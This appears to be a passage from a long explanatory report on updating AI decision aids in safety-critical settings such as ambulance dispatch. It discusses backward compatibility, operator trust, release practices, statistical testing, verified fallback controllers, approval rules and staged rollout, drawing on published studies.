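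Those 30 new errors can easily do more harm than the 40 repairs prevent. Suppose dispatchers used to catch 40 of the old version's 50 errors and miss ten. After the update, they catch eight of the ten remaining old errors but only six of the 30 unfamiliar ones. Uncaught errors rise from ten to 26, although the aid has become more accurate. If dispatchers still miss two of the old errors, the update reduces uncaught errors only if they catch more than 22 of the 30 new ones. They may also keep rejecting the 40 repaired recommendations out of habit, which wastes time and sometimes replaces a good route with a worse one.

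This loss arises only because the dispatchers were catching some of the aid's errors before the update. If automation bias had led them to accept every recommendation, the update would have cut the number of errors that got through from 50 to 40.

The score also counts every case equally. Bansal and colleagues distinguish an update that adds no new errors at all from one that adds none in the cases where a particular user trusts the aid. A new error does little harm on calls that dispatchers always double-check, but may go unnoticed for weeks on routine daytime calls.

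### A more accurate aid and a less successful team

Bansal and colleagues tested the argument with a game. Participants hired online sorted boxes into defective and not defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The right answers were random, so participants couldn't get better at judging the boxes themselves and could only learn which ones Marvin got wrong, for example those that were both blue and square.

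Accepting Marvin's advice earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Participants could instead choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80 percent of the time, so someone who accepted everything would earn nothing on average. Someone who knew exactly when Marvin was wrong could average 3.2 cents a box.

Halfway through the 150 boxes, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 percent. For one group, Marvin now erred on only some of the cases it had got wrong before, such as boxes that were small as well as blue and square. The update improved this group's results. For another group, Marvin made new kinds of error. Their results dropped after the update and later stabilised. They did worse than people who had kept the less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn its weaknesses again.

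Such a loss could be large under the study's payment scheme. If every new error fell on boxes a participant had learned to accept, and she kept to her old rule, her average earnings would drop from 3.2 cents a box to 0.2. The average for someone who had learned nothing and accepted everything would rise from zero to 1 cent.

Dispatchers know their city, so they can recognise a bad route even if the aid has never proposed it before. Participants in the game had no such knowledge, which probably made the update more harmful. But they learned the result after every box, while a dispatcher may never learn that an accepted route was the slower one. Relearning could therefore take much longer in real work.

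### A penalty for new errors

Ordinary retraining ignores the old version entirely, so it has no reason to preserve what operators have learned. Bansal and colleagues proposed adding a penalty to the loss:

total loss = loss on all examples + λ × loss on examples the old version got right

The number λ sets how much compatibility matters. With λ at 2, a mistake on an example the old model got right counts three times as much as a mistake on one it got wrong. The team also tried training the new model to imitate the old model's answers, but this can pass on the old model's mistakes unless developers limit imitation to examples the old model got right.

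To see how compatible ordinary updates are, the researchers trained a first model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000. They did this with two kinds of model on three tasks: predicting whether convicts would reoffend, whether hospital patients would die and whether borrowers would default. The second model was always better on average, but the compatibility scores ranged from 40 to 76 percent. The lowest score came from a model of hospital deaths, which got wrong 60 percent of the cases its predecessor had got right. A night's retraining changes a model far less than an increase from 200 to 5,000 examples does, so a rapidly retrained aid should score higher.

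With the penalty, developers could at first gain a good deal of compatibility while losing little accuracy. Beyond a certain point, each further gain required a larger loss of accuracy. A moderate penalty therefore looks like a precaution that reduces accuracy only slightly, provided that the stored answers are current. If roadworks have made the old routes wrong and nobody has corrected the stored cases, the penalty will keep the aid recommending those routes.

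*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tailors the penalty to individual users. In one test, choosing the best variant for each user improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by 12.7 percent on average, though the gain was about 4 percent for some users and 60 percent for one. An ambulance service would have another reason to be cautious, because two dispatchers in the same room could get different advice about the same call.

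### Regressions between language model versions

Newer models have the same problem. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared old and new versions of small open language models on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. They measured the negative flip rate, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong. This rate equals 1 minus the compatibility score, so it would be 3.2 percent for the dispatch update above.

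On one set of programming problems, each updated model failed between 10 and 17 problems that its older version had solved. Each comparison covered between 43 and 125 previously solved problems, so every updated model failed at least 8 percent of them. In another test, the older version of the model Qwen correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but the newer version named the howler monkey.

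Sheng and Lu set every model to choose its most probable next word, so each version always gave the same answer to the same question. A user of the old version would still have been surprised by the new one. The new version also failed on some questions that the old one had answered correctly and without difficulty. An operator therefore cannot assume that a new version's errors will be limited to cases that were already doubtful.

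Sheng and Lu looked for a warning signal that software could compute while the model is in use. The new model's confidence in its answer worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and programming, measures of how far the update had shifted the model's probabilities more often added useful information. No signal was best on every type of task. Software with a reliable signal could send risky cases back to the old version, which Sheng and Lu demonstrated on a small scale. But dispatchers would then face a mixture of two versions, which might be harder to learn than either one.

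*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined six families of language models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. With one set of instructions, Llama 3.1 got 6.7 percent of the judgements wrong that Llama 3 had got right. Such regressions became rarer as the models matured, but another set of instructions produced far more of them in nearly every family. A service that changes its aid's instructions and model at the same time may therefore find it hard to tell which change caused a new error.

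Rolling back from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3 lost 21.8 percent of the newer model's correct judgements. If a service rolls back an update the day after release, its dispatchers still remember how the old version behaved. After six months they may have forgotten, and the rollback would then expose them to unfamiliar errors, just as a new update would.

### Trust after an error

Operators can adapt to a new version only if their trust changes when its reliability does. In experiments, trust also responds to factors other than reliability. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people used an automated aid to help them identify images they had seen earlier. An error by the aid reduced their trust more when the final outcome was bad. If dispatchers react the same way, a bad route will reduce their trust less when someone corrects it in time than when it delays an ambulance, even though the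 aid made the same mistake.

Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020) asked in *Watch Me Improve* whether people return to an aid that visibly learns. Their 452 participants forecast the number of calls to a call centre, then saw an advisor's estimate and could revise their own. The researchers measured the weight participants gave the advice by how far they moved towards it. Someone who moved from 5,000 to 5,400 after seeing advice of 6,000 gave it a weight of 40 percent.

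Some participants encountered the advisor only in the final round, which counted towards their pay. Others first saw its errors over eight practice rounds, during which it either improved or did not.

| What participants had seen | Weight given to software | Weight given to a human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| Errors without improvement | 39.9% | 64.2% |
| Errors with improvement | 63.6% | 54.9% |

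The software lost nearly half its influence when people saw it err, and regained most of that loss when they saw it improve. Yet the improving software had a higher average error, 6.3 percent compared with 5.5 percent for the software that did not improve, though both had the same error in the last practice round. People had some reason to trust the improving software more, since its error had fallen from 12 percent in the first round and might have kept falling. But a retrained aid rarely improves so smoothly, and the experiment did not test how people respond when an improving system suddenly gets worse at something.

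People do not always prefer an improving system, either. In *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI*, Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge imaginary candidates for jobs in sales, law, logistics and tattoo design. Participants preferred humans to AI when performance was constant, but not when it was improving. But in an earlier experiment with tattoos alone, people rated steady quality about 1.1 points higher on a ten-point scale than improvement to the same level. None of these choices carried risk, so they are weak evidence of what control room operators would prefer.

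Reports that one obvious mistake drives people away should also be read with caution. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants changed their estimates on the next task in 10.7 percent of cases after an apparently obvious AI error, compared with 22.0 percent otherwise. Adjusting for differences between people, rounds and starting beliefs reduced the gap to less than one percentage point, and it was no longer statistically significant. Much of the raw gap probably came from people who seldom change their estimates anyway.

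Operators' trust can also remain too low after an aid improves. In *Leaving money on the table*, Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) compared people's use of a diagnostic aid with the best possible strategy and found that people fell furthest short of it when the aid was most reliable. An ambulance service could therefore retrain its aid successfully and see only part of the gain in its dispatchers' decisions.

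### The case for learning together

A fixed aid would not stay predictable for long. If the city opens a new road or changes the bridge's timetable, the aid starts to make errors in new places, and dispatchers get no release note to warn them. They have to keep learning where it makes errors whether or not it is retrained.

Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, argue for deliberate joint learning, in which the aid adapts to operators' feedback while operators keep updating their mental models of the aid. The team includes people from power grid, railway and air traffic organisations. One proposed assistant would suggest ways to relieve overloaded power lines and learn continuously from operators' responses. Another would propose how to divide airspace among controllers and learn from supervisors' logged decisions. Operators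 could explore alternatives with the aid, because the team thinks simple explanations often leave people to take the system on trust.

The idea is plausible, and a joint learner could correct errors that a fixed aid would repeat for months. But the paper argues for the idea without testing it in a trial, and it describes real examples as still limited. It also does not measure whether operators' knowledge of such an aid keeps up as it changes.

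Its railway example shows where joint learning would be safest. Railway signals work independently of the software that helps to reschedule trains, so a bad rescheduling decision can cause delays but should not create danger. Engineers have limited the possible harm, so operators can tolerate an occasional surprise from the software. With an ambulance dispatch aid, the only separate safeguard is the dispatcher.

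A better display may also reduce how much operators need to remember about the aid. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues) describes GridOptions, a tool in a power grid control room that shows evidence for and against several options. An operator who sees that evidence can judge the current case instead of relying on past experience with the tool. A dispatcher's screen might show that the bridge route saves four minutes but that nobody has confirmed the bridge is open. This would help only if the evidence includes the fact that matters and the dispatcher has time to read it.

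How fast operators can adapt depends largely on how often they meet each new kind of error. At 200 recommendations a day, the updated dispatch aid makes about six new errors daily. If these are of five kinds and 20 dispatchers share the work equally, each dispatcher meets a given kind about once in 17 days. If it takes three encounters to recognise a pattern, learning it takes 50 days. With weekly updates, the errors could change long before anyone had learned them. If dispatchers share what they notice, for example at shift handovers, they collectively meet each kind three times in two and a half days. Keeping up with the updates therefore looks much more realistic when the whole control room learns together, although this estimate assumes that someone recognises each error when it occurs.

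### Telling operators what changed

Developers can speed this up by telling operators about an update, but the choice of example matters. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 participants corrected an agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a grid. After each round of corrections, the agent switched to whichever of several ready-made behaviours best matched the participant's corrections.

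In the group that received only a text notice of each update, the update improved results on the board the participant had corrected in 74 percent of comparisons, but across a wider set of boards in only 65 percent. Even accurate, well-meant corrections often failed to improve the agent overall.

The other groups saw the old and new behaviour side by side and could reject the update. One group compared the two versions on the board they had just corrected, and another on the board where the versions' scores differed most. When an update had made the agent worse overall, the first group chose correctly only 42.0 percent of the time, compared with 72.7 percent for the second. The first group's result was worse than the 50 percent expected from guessing, although the researchers had warned everyone that updates could do harm. Yet the two groups were about equally satisfied with what they had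 seen.

Replaying the midnight call to show that the aid now avoids the bridge would answer the dispatcher's complaint, but it would tell her little about how the aid handles the rest of the city. Solomon and colleagues' results suggest also showing her the calls on which the two versions disagree most. Developers can find these calls automatically, but somebody has to decide which version is right. That is harder in dispatching than in the experiment, where the researchers could calculate every score exactly. The experiment's participants were not experts, and professionals may be better at spotting a bad update.

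The wording of a notice also matters. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a social chatbot that corrected its own error kept its credibility better than one that someone else corrected. Participants took the admission as a sign of honesty, although some did not fully regain their trust. A message that admits a mistake and announces a repair might therefore raise dispatchers' trust even if the repair failed. A notice would be more useful if it listed the kinds of call on which the advice has changed and the known problems that remain.

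Frequent releases make notices less effective. If a new version came out every five hours, a rate Cursor can reach, dispatchers would receive nearly five notices a day, and most people would soon stop reading them.

### Guided practice and fixed release times

Operators can learn things from practice that they can't learn from a notice. In *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes* (Patton, Clegg and colleagues, 2025), participants studied ships' movements with a machine-learning aid. In earlier experiments from the same line of research, described in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, participants had to find a hostile ship among several moving ones and work out whether it was shadowing their own ship or hunting it.

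Patton and colleagues first required participants to gather a lot of evidence and use the aid heavily, then let them choose how much evidence to collect and when to use the aid. Participants did less of both than the training had required, but performed better than in trials without the aid. This is encouraging for short guided practice, although some of the gain may have come from the aid itself, and the habits had already begun to weaken. The study trained people to use an aid, so it doesn't show whether they can keep up with one that developers retrain.

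If 20 dispatchers each practice for half an hour with every new release, each release takes ten hours of staff time. That adds up to 40 hours a year with four releases and 520 with weekly releases. A service could reserve practice for updates that change many recommendations or affect dangerous cases, and use notices for the rest.

Fixed release times require fewer resources. If the dispatch aid changes only on Monday mornings, dispatchers know when to be more careful, supervisors can put extra staff on that shift, and the aid never changes partway through a night shift. Dispatchers also never see errors that developers introduce and fix between releases. However, knowing the schedule doesn't help anyone locate new errors, and a week's changes arrive together.

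Waiting until Monday to release the update does less harm than it might seem, because dispatchers know the unrepaired errors best. The update described earlier repairs eight errors a day, so delaying it by half a week leaves 28 in place. Dispatchers who catch 80 percent of those would miss about six. On the assumptions used above, they would miss almost five of the update's new errors every day.

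This reasoning does not apply to errors that operators seldom catch or that can kill someone the first time they occur. If the aid proposes a dangerous route that dispatchers tend to accept, the developers should block that route the same night and tell everyone on shift.

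## What testing one version shows about the next

When developers update a decision aid overnight to block a dangerous route, dispatchers start the morning shift with a version that nobody has tested for long. The old version may have a year of good results, but how much those results count in the new version's favour depends on what the tests measured and what the update changed.

### The argument against learning in use

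Assurance is the evidence and argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A short argument holds that a system cannot keep its assurance if it learns in use:

1. Assurance concerns a particular behaviour, meaning which outputs the system gives for which inputs.
2. An update changes that behaviour in ways that nobody knows beforehand.
3. Therefore the assurance for the old version does not cover the new one.

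Assurance mostly concerns a particular behaviour. For a large neural network, the main evidence is test results, which describe only the version tested. An ambulance service may also rely on a rule outside the model that blocks closed roads whatever the model proposes. Retraining does not change that rule, so the evidence about it still holds. Evidence about how well dispatchers catch errors is less reliable after retraining, because they learned to catch the old version's errors.

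Assurance from testing can also become outdated when a system's behaviour stays fixed. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) cites studies in which locked medical algorithms became less accurate as patients and clinical practice changed. Goodman and colleagues produced the same effect on a small scale with an image classifier trained on digits rotated by up to 10 degrees. It recognised every digit at rotations of 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22 percent at 90 to 120 degrees.

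It is also mostly true that nobody knows beforehand what an update will change, since a night's retraining can alter any answer a large model gives. But developers can measure the changes before release by running both versions on the same recent calls. Where the two versions agree, the new one fails only if the old one failed too. This gives a limit:

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of calls where the new version differs and fails

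Suppose earlier tests put the old version's rate of dangerous recommendations below 1 in 1,000, and the versions differ on 7 percent of 3,000 recent calls. Reviewers then have to judge the new version's recommendations on only those 210 calls instead of all 3,000. If they find none dangerous, the service can be at least 90 percent confident that the new version's rate is below 2 in 1,000. This assumes that the reviewers judge correctly, that the calls are typical, and that the old result is still current.

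By this argument, an old test result cannot simply be copied onto a new version's record, but a comparison between the versions can still build on it.

### How many cases a test needs

In the following calculations, a failure is a dangerous recommendation, which should be much rarer than the ten ordinary errors the dispatch aid makes each day. If a version fails with probability p on each case, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is:

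(1 − p)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures drops to 5 percent after 2,995 cases, so developers need about 3,000 failure-free cases to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is lower than that. The dispatch aid makes 200 recommendations a day, so this takes 15 days. If developers replaced a version after five hours, as Cursor can do with its coding model, that version would make only about 42 recommendations.

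| Time in use without a failure | Recommendations | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 42 | 6.9% |
| 1 day | 200 | 1.5% |
| 1 week | 1,400 | 0.21% |
| 15 days | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 1 year | 73,000 | 0.004% |

A rate of 6.9 percent would mean 14 dangerous recommendations a day, so five hours without one show very little. Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean one every five days. The service would need to run for about three years without a failure to show that failures happen less than once a year.

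These figures are the best case. A single failure during the test raises the number of cases needed from 3,000 to about 4,700. If dispatchers notice only 80 percent of failures, the test needs about 3,750 cases with no noticed failures to show the same thing. A good version can also fail the test by bad luck. One that fails once in 10,000 cases has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 3,000.

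The test cases must also resemble future cases. A fifteen-day test in July includes no icy roads, and 100 calls from one storm are weaker evidence than 100 calls from different weeks.

### Stored cases and simulation

A computer can quickly run 3,000 stored calls through a candidate version, so testing before release need not stop at 42. But developers reuse the same calls. If they adjust a candidate until it passes, they gradually fit it to those calls, and the result no longer shows how it will perform on new ones. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, avoid this by testing each candidate only on data that arrives after its developers have proposed it. This method is sound, but it requires waiting for new data, which testing on stored calls was meant to avoid.

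Stored calls also cannot show what would have followed from a different choice. If the new version would have sent the last free ambulance north, the recording still has that ambulance waiting in the south for the next call. A simulator can model how sending it north would affect later calls.

Ignoring how a car's actions change what happens next can make a large difference to a collision prediction. *Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used recorded driving scenes in which a quick check that ignores these effects predicted a near-collision. A fuller simulation that includes them contradicted the check in about 13 percent of scenes. When the check predicted a collision less than a second away, it was wrong more than a third of the time.

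However, a simulator contains only what its makers put into it. If they left out the bridge's timetable, every simulated midnight crossing would succeed, and running three million instead of 3,000 would not reveal the mistake. Simulation therefore seems most useful for trying rare situations that the developers already know about, such as two major accidents at once, and for comparing two versions under identical conditions.

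### Changes that provably preserve a property

Some updates do not need to be retested for a particular property, because a proof has already shown that they preserve it. Gordon (2000), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, studied software agents that follow finite-state plans. Such a plan has a fixed set of states, such as "waiting for a call" and "crew assigned", and conditions for moving between them. A program called a model checker searches every state the plan can reach, and either confirms that the plan has a required property or produces a sequence of steps that violates it.

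Gordon considered two types of property in detail. An invariance property requires that something never happens, for example that the aid never assigns two crews to one minor call. A response property requires that one event is eventually followed by another, for example that every call eventually gets a crew.

| Change to a plan that has the property | Invariance property | Response property |
|---|---|---|
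| Remove a transition or make its condition stricter | Always preserved | Always preserved |
| Add a transition or loosen its condition | May fail | May fail |
| Move a condition to another existing transition from the same state, or stay in that state instead | Always preserved | May fail |

Removing a transition from the plan is safe because every remaining sequence of actions was already possible, and the model checker had verified them all. Adding a transition creates new sequences that the model checker has not verified.

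Moving a condition can create an endless loop. Suppose the dispatch aid offers a call to a second crew if the first hasn't answered within a minute, and an update makes it keep waiting for the first crew instead. The aid still never assigns two crews to the same call, but if the first crew never answers, no crew is sent to the patient.

A change that is guaranteed to prevent an error can still be useless. If it removed every route, the aid would never propose a closed bridge, but it couldn't propose an open one either. Gordon therefore notes that the learner needs a separate check that some workable plan remains.

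For changes without a guarantee, Gordon developed methods that reuse the earlier verification and recheck only what the change could affect. In her experiments, one was up to half a billion times faster than rechecking the whole plan. This speed matters because the work of checking several agents' combined plan grows exponentially with the number of agents. A service that linked its dispatch aid to the aids of five hospitals would have far more to check than if it ran its own aid alone.

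A large neural network is not a plan of this type, so these results do not show that a retrained model proposes good routes. The results could still apply to the procedure around the model, such as the order in which the software proposes a crew, waits for an answer and tries another. Developers could then change that procedure quickly and know that every call still leads to some proposal.

### A verified controller that can take over

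Engineers can also leave the learned part unproven and prove properties of the system around it. They originally developed the Simplex architecture to test complex new controllers and update them while a system is running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It combines a high-performance controller that has no safety guarantee with a simpler one that engineers have verified. A monitor selects which one controls the system.

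In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) applied this to voltage control in a small local power grid. Their high-performance controller is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. They use a barrier certificate to decide when to switch from this network to the verified controller. The certificate is a function h of the grid's state that is negative in every unsafe state. They prove that h cannot fall from positive to negative under the verified controller.

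Before each action of the neural controller, the monitor predicts h one time step ahead and subtracts the largest possible error in that prediction:

switch if predicted h − largest error ≤ 0

For example, suppose h is 0.5, the time step is 0.1 seconds and the largest error is 0.05. If the neural controller's next action would make h fall by 3 per second, the predicted value of h is 0.2. Subtracting the error leaves 0.15, so the neural controller stays in charge. If h would fall by 5 per second, the result is −0.05 and the verified controller takes over. The monitor also switches to the verified controller when the grid is so close to its operating limits that the error estimate might not hold.

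The safety proof assumes that the grid starts in a state from which the verified controller can keep it safe, and that the equations describe the grid correctly. It assumes nothing about the neural controller, so it would still hold if developers retrained that controller every five hours. In simulations, the grid stayed safe even when the team deliberately attacked the neural controller.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) adds a module that retrains the neural controller after a takeover, to remove the fault that caused it. The verified controller keeps the system safe during retraining, and the monitor can later return control to the neural one. The team tested this on three control problems but had not yet established statistical limits on how much the retraining improves safety or performance. If retraining made the neural controller worse, the verified one would take over more often,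 reducing performance but not safety.

It is hard to find a fallback for a decision aid. An ambulance service has no equation that predicts how its patients will fare and no dispatch rule that anyone has proved safe. Sending the nearest free ambulance is simple but sometimes wrong. The dispatcher can act as a fallback, but an unverified one, because people tend to accept wrong advice from a system they trust.

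The method works better where someone can state an exact limit. A drug-dosing aid could have a fixed maximum for each patient's weight, and a simple program could replace any higher recommendation with a prompt for the doctor to decide. Developers could then retrain the model without having to test again for doses above the maximum. They would still have to test whether the doses below it were appropriate.

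### Small losses that add up

Developers who cannot prove anything about an update's effects can still test each update against an earlier version before releasing it. These tests usually allow the new version to be slightly worse on some measure, because a small loss is often worth a gain elsewhere and no finite test can show that there was no loss at all. Suppose each update to the dispatch aid is allowed to lower accuracy by up to half a percentage point compared with the previous version. After 20 updates, accuracy could have fallen from 95 to 85 percent without a single failed test.

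Statisticians call this bio-creep, a term from trials in which each new drug has to be nearly as good as the last. Feng and colleagues argue that the risk is greater with software because developers can propose new versions quickly and easily. In one simulation, they tracked a diagnostic model's sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. They made each proposed version 2.5 percentage points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. The rules allowed a loss of up to five points.

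| Approval rule | Average number of versions approved, including the first | Final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 1.0 | 78.8% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 9.9 | 71.5% |
| Compare with the first version | 2.2 | 77.9% |
| Compare with every approved version, within an error budget | 2.0 | 77.8% |

Comparing each proposed update only with the version before it let through about nine updates. The final model would have missed 73 more of every 1,000 sick patients than the original.

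Comparing each update with the first version creates a different problem, because an update can be worse than the current model and still pass. In another simulation, the proposed updates improved for a while and then fluctuated. The rule kept approving any update about as good as the weak original, so the model lost much of its improvement. Sensitivity ended at 74.9 percent, compared with 79.9 percent under the error budget.

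The budget deals with a further problem, which is luck. If developers test a useless update at the usual 5 percent level, it has a 5 percent chance of passing as an improvement. With 20 useless updates, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 percent

At one update every five hours, those 20 attempts take about four days. Feng and colleagues' budget limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window. Each test uses part of the budget, and the developers get that part back when the test leaves the window. In the simulations, the limit was 0.2 bad approvals in a window of 15 time points, or a little over 1 percent per test if the developers divide it evenly.

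To keep the total risk across 20 updates at 5 percent, developers could test each one at the 0.25 percent level, but they would then need roughly twice as many cases to keep the same chance of recognising a real improvement.

The delay lowers average sensitivity when the updates are good. In a simulation where each proposed update was four points better than the current version, average sensitivity over the whole run was 79.0 percent when every update went straight into use, 75.3 percent under the budget, and 68.2 percent with no updates. The budget kept about two-thirds of the benefit of updating.

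All of this assumes that a version that is better today will still be better next month. When Feng and colleagues made the ranking of versions change over time, the budgeted rule ended with a sensitivity of 63.3 percent, compared with 77.3 percent for the version that never changed. Updates that looked good at first performed badly later. Feng and colleagues advise developers to check that rankings are reasonably stable before relying on such a rule, and suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

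Feng later designed an approval method for changing conditions. It starts with many approval strategies, from very cautious to very trusting, and gives more weight to those that would have done well so far. It can also withhold a prediction, which counts as a fixed loss. If that loss is 0.10, on a scale where the worst possible prediction has a loss of 1, and the designers allow a margin of 0.02, the average loss will not exceed 0.12.

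The guarantee holds only if conditions change gradually and the true answer is known for a fresh sample of cases at every step. A dispatch service doesn't have those answers for routes its crews did not take. The harm from withholding advice also isn't fixed, because it depends on whether the dispatcher is busy with another emergency.

### Asking a person

A learning system can also leave unfamiliar cases to someone more knowledgeable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, analysed this approach for irreversible errors. At each step, the system either acts or asks a mentor, whose way of deciding never changes. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the chances at each step, so small risks accumulate quickly. A system that is 99.9 percent safe at each step has only a 37 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe over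 1,000 steps.

The first theorem is that a system that asks for help in a share of cases that shrinks towards zero is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the long run, even if its mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small groups, each with its own right action, so the system learns nothing about one group from an answer about another. If it asks too few questions, it has to guess in most groups.

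The outlook is better if the mentor's way of deciding belongs to a known family of rules that is simple enough to learn. For that case, Plaut and his co-authors give an algorithm that does two things:

- It asks at random from time to time, to find out which rule in the family best matches the mentor's answers.
- It asks whenever the current case is too different from every earlier case in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take.

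Over a long enough period, the algorithm becomes almost as safe as the mentor and almost stops asking for help. This also assumes that an action the mentor chose in one case is nearly as safe in similar cases. The closed bridge breaks this assumption too, and nothing would prompt the aid to ask unless its inputs include whether the bridge is open.

"Long enough" can be very long. If n numbers describe each case and the system handles T cases, the limit on the number of questions grows roughly like this:

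T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

Ignoring constant factors, the theorem's worst-case limit for a million cases is 100,000 questions when one number describes each case, and about 720,000 when ten numbers do. The dispatch aid would take almost 14 years to handle a million calls. A real system might ask far fewer questions, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to systems that must also do useful work, in settings where one action can permanently rule out others. It adds the rule about asking in unfamiliar cases to a suitable ordinary learning algorithm, so developers would not have to design everything from scratch. Both papers judge the system only against its mentor, so if the mentor regularly sends crews the wrong way, a system that does equally badly still satisfies the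 theorem.

### A guarantee that follows the model

*Careful Judge*, published in October 2026, comes closest to directly answering the argument against learning in use. Its system, CARE, handles yes-or-no decisions. It starts with an AI model's answer, uses past reviews to learn where people tend to disagree with that model, and corrects the answer in similar cases.

CARE then uses the reviewed cases to calculate how confident the corrected model must be for its answer to be accepted. When the model's confidence is below that threshold, a person makes the final decision, which becomes new training data. CARE recalculates the threshold as learning changes the model. It also weights the reviewed cases because they are not a random sample.

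Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrong final decision stays within a user-set limit at every step, for any model or method of correction. The proof makes the demanding assumptions that cases are independent draws from an unchanging population and that the human reviewer is always right. The limit applies to the average across cases, so errors may still be concentrated in one type of case.

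The team compared CARE with a method that sets a confidence threshold but never improves the model. With the limit at 5 percent, these were typical results:

| Task | Cases sent to people, threshold only | Cases sent to people, CARE | Final errors, CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting near-collisions | 50.3% | 26.6% | 4.4% |
| Detecting hate speech | 54.0% | 21.5% | 3.7% |
| Spotting workplace hazards | 57.1% | 21.7% | 3.8% |
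| Deciding whether a robot should act | 90.5% | 50.8% | 4.8% |

These are large savings, but 5 percent is a loose limit for safety-critical work. On the driving task, a 1 percent limit required sending 74.6 percent of cases to people, and the team tested no stricter limit.

The paper's main text states that errors stayed below every limit, but its detailed results for hate speech include error rates of 1.02 percent at a limit of 1 percent and 5.31 percent at a limit of 5 percent. The excesses are small, and the experiments used approximations to the method in the proof, so these results do not refute the proof, but they show that errors can slightly exceed a guaranteed limit in practice.

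No human reviewers took part in the tests. The "human" answers were labels already in the datasets or, for driving, simulation results. Real reviewers make mistakes. If they had been wrong on 5 percent of the driving cases they received, the final error rate would have risen from 4.4 to 5.7 percent, over the limit, even before CARE learned anything from the wrong answers.

### Aids whose safe outputs nobody can define

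Nobody can write a formula for a safe ambulance dispatch, because the right choice depends on the patient, the traffic, the other calls waiting and what may happen in the next half hour. Proofs and verified fallbacks can therefore cover only the few dangers that can be stated exactly, such as closed roads. Those are worth covering because the protection still works after every update.

For everything else, statistical testing of every update suits such an aid best, because reviewers only have to recognise a bad recommendation, not define a good one in advance. Experienced dispatchers can often spot one, although they will disagree about some cases.

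Handing uncertain calls to dispatchers is useful, but it cannot replace the tests. It works only if the aid's confidence is low on the calls it gets wrong, and an update can change that too. Dispatchers already decide every call, so handing one over would mean showing no recommendation or marking the recommendation as doubtful. Dispatchers might then check unmarked recommendations less carefully.

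This choice limits how often the dispatch service can release a new version. If each version needs 3,000 fresh calls, the limit is about two a month. Developers can still retrain every night, but dispatchers will never use most of the resulting versions.

### Shadow running

The safest way to collect fresh calls is shadow running. The old and new versions both receive every live call, and the software records the new version's recommendations without showing them to anyone. Dispatchers keep using the old version, so a bad candidate harms nobody. Several candidates can run on the same calls, and the cases are as current as possible.

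If the old and new versions differ on 7 percent of calls, they disagree on about 14 calls a day. One experienced dispatcher could review those calls each morning, ideally without knowing which version made which recommendation. After 15 days, the service would have compared the versions on 3,000 calls and reviewed about 210 disagreements. It should also review some calls on which the versions agreed, since both may be wrong.

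Shadow running cannot measure how long the new version's routes would have taken, because no crew drove them. It also cannot show whether dispatchers would trust the new version too much or reject good advice because it looks unfamiliar. Like stored cases, it always starts from the situation the old version helped to create. If the new version would have left the south of the city without an ambulance, the shadow record will not include the calls that would have gone wrong as a result.

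### Staged release

To answer those questions, somebody has to use the new version. In a staged release, a small part of the service gets it first, and the rest gets it only if the results are good. The dispatch service might use it for a tenth of its calls, or 20 a day.

Finding a fault takes about as many calls in a staged release as in a full one. Suppose the new version makes a dangerous recommendation once in 100 calls. Developers need about 300 calls for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, and those calls will contain three dangerous recommendations on average, however many dispatchers share them. If the service handles 200 calls a day, a full release reaches 300 calls in a day and a half, while a release to a tenth of the service takes 15 days.

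Staging does limit the harm between the first failure and the moment somebody acts on it. If it takes two days to trace a bad dispatch to the update, a full release produces four more dangerous recommendations in that time, while the smaller release produces 0.4 on average. A small first stage therefore prevents more harm when feedback takes longer to arrive.

It is better to test a new version on randomly chosen dispatchers than on volunteers, who are likely to be keen and skilled and may catch errors that their colleagues would miss. Splitting the service by district gives each control desk a single version to learn. But districts share ambulances, so a new version may look good in the north because it draws crews from the south. The service should therefore track response times across the whole city, not only in the districts using the new version.

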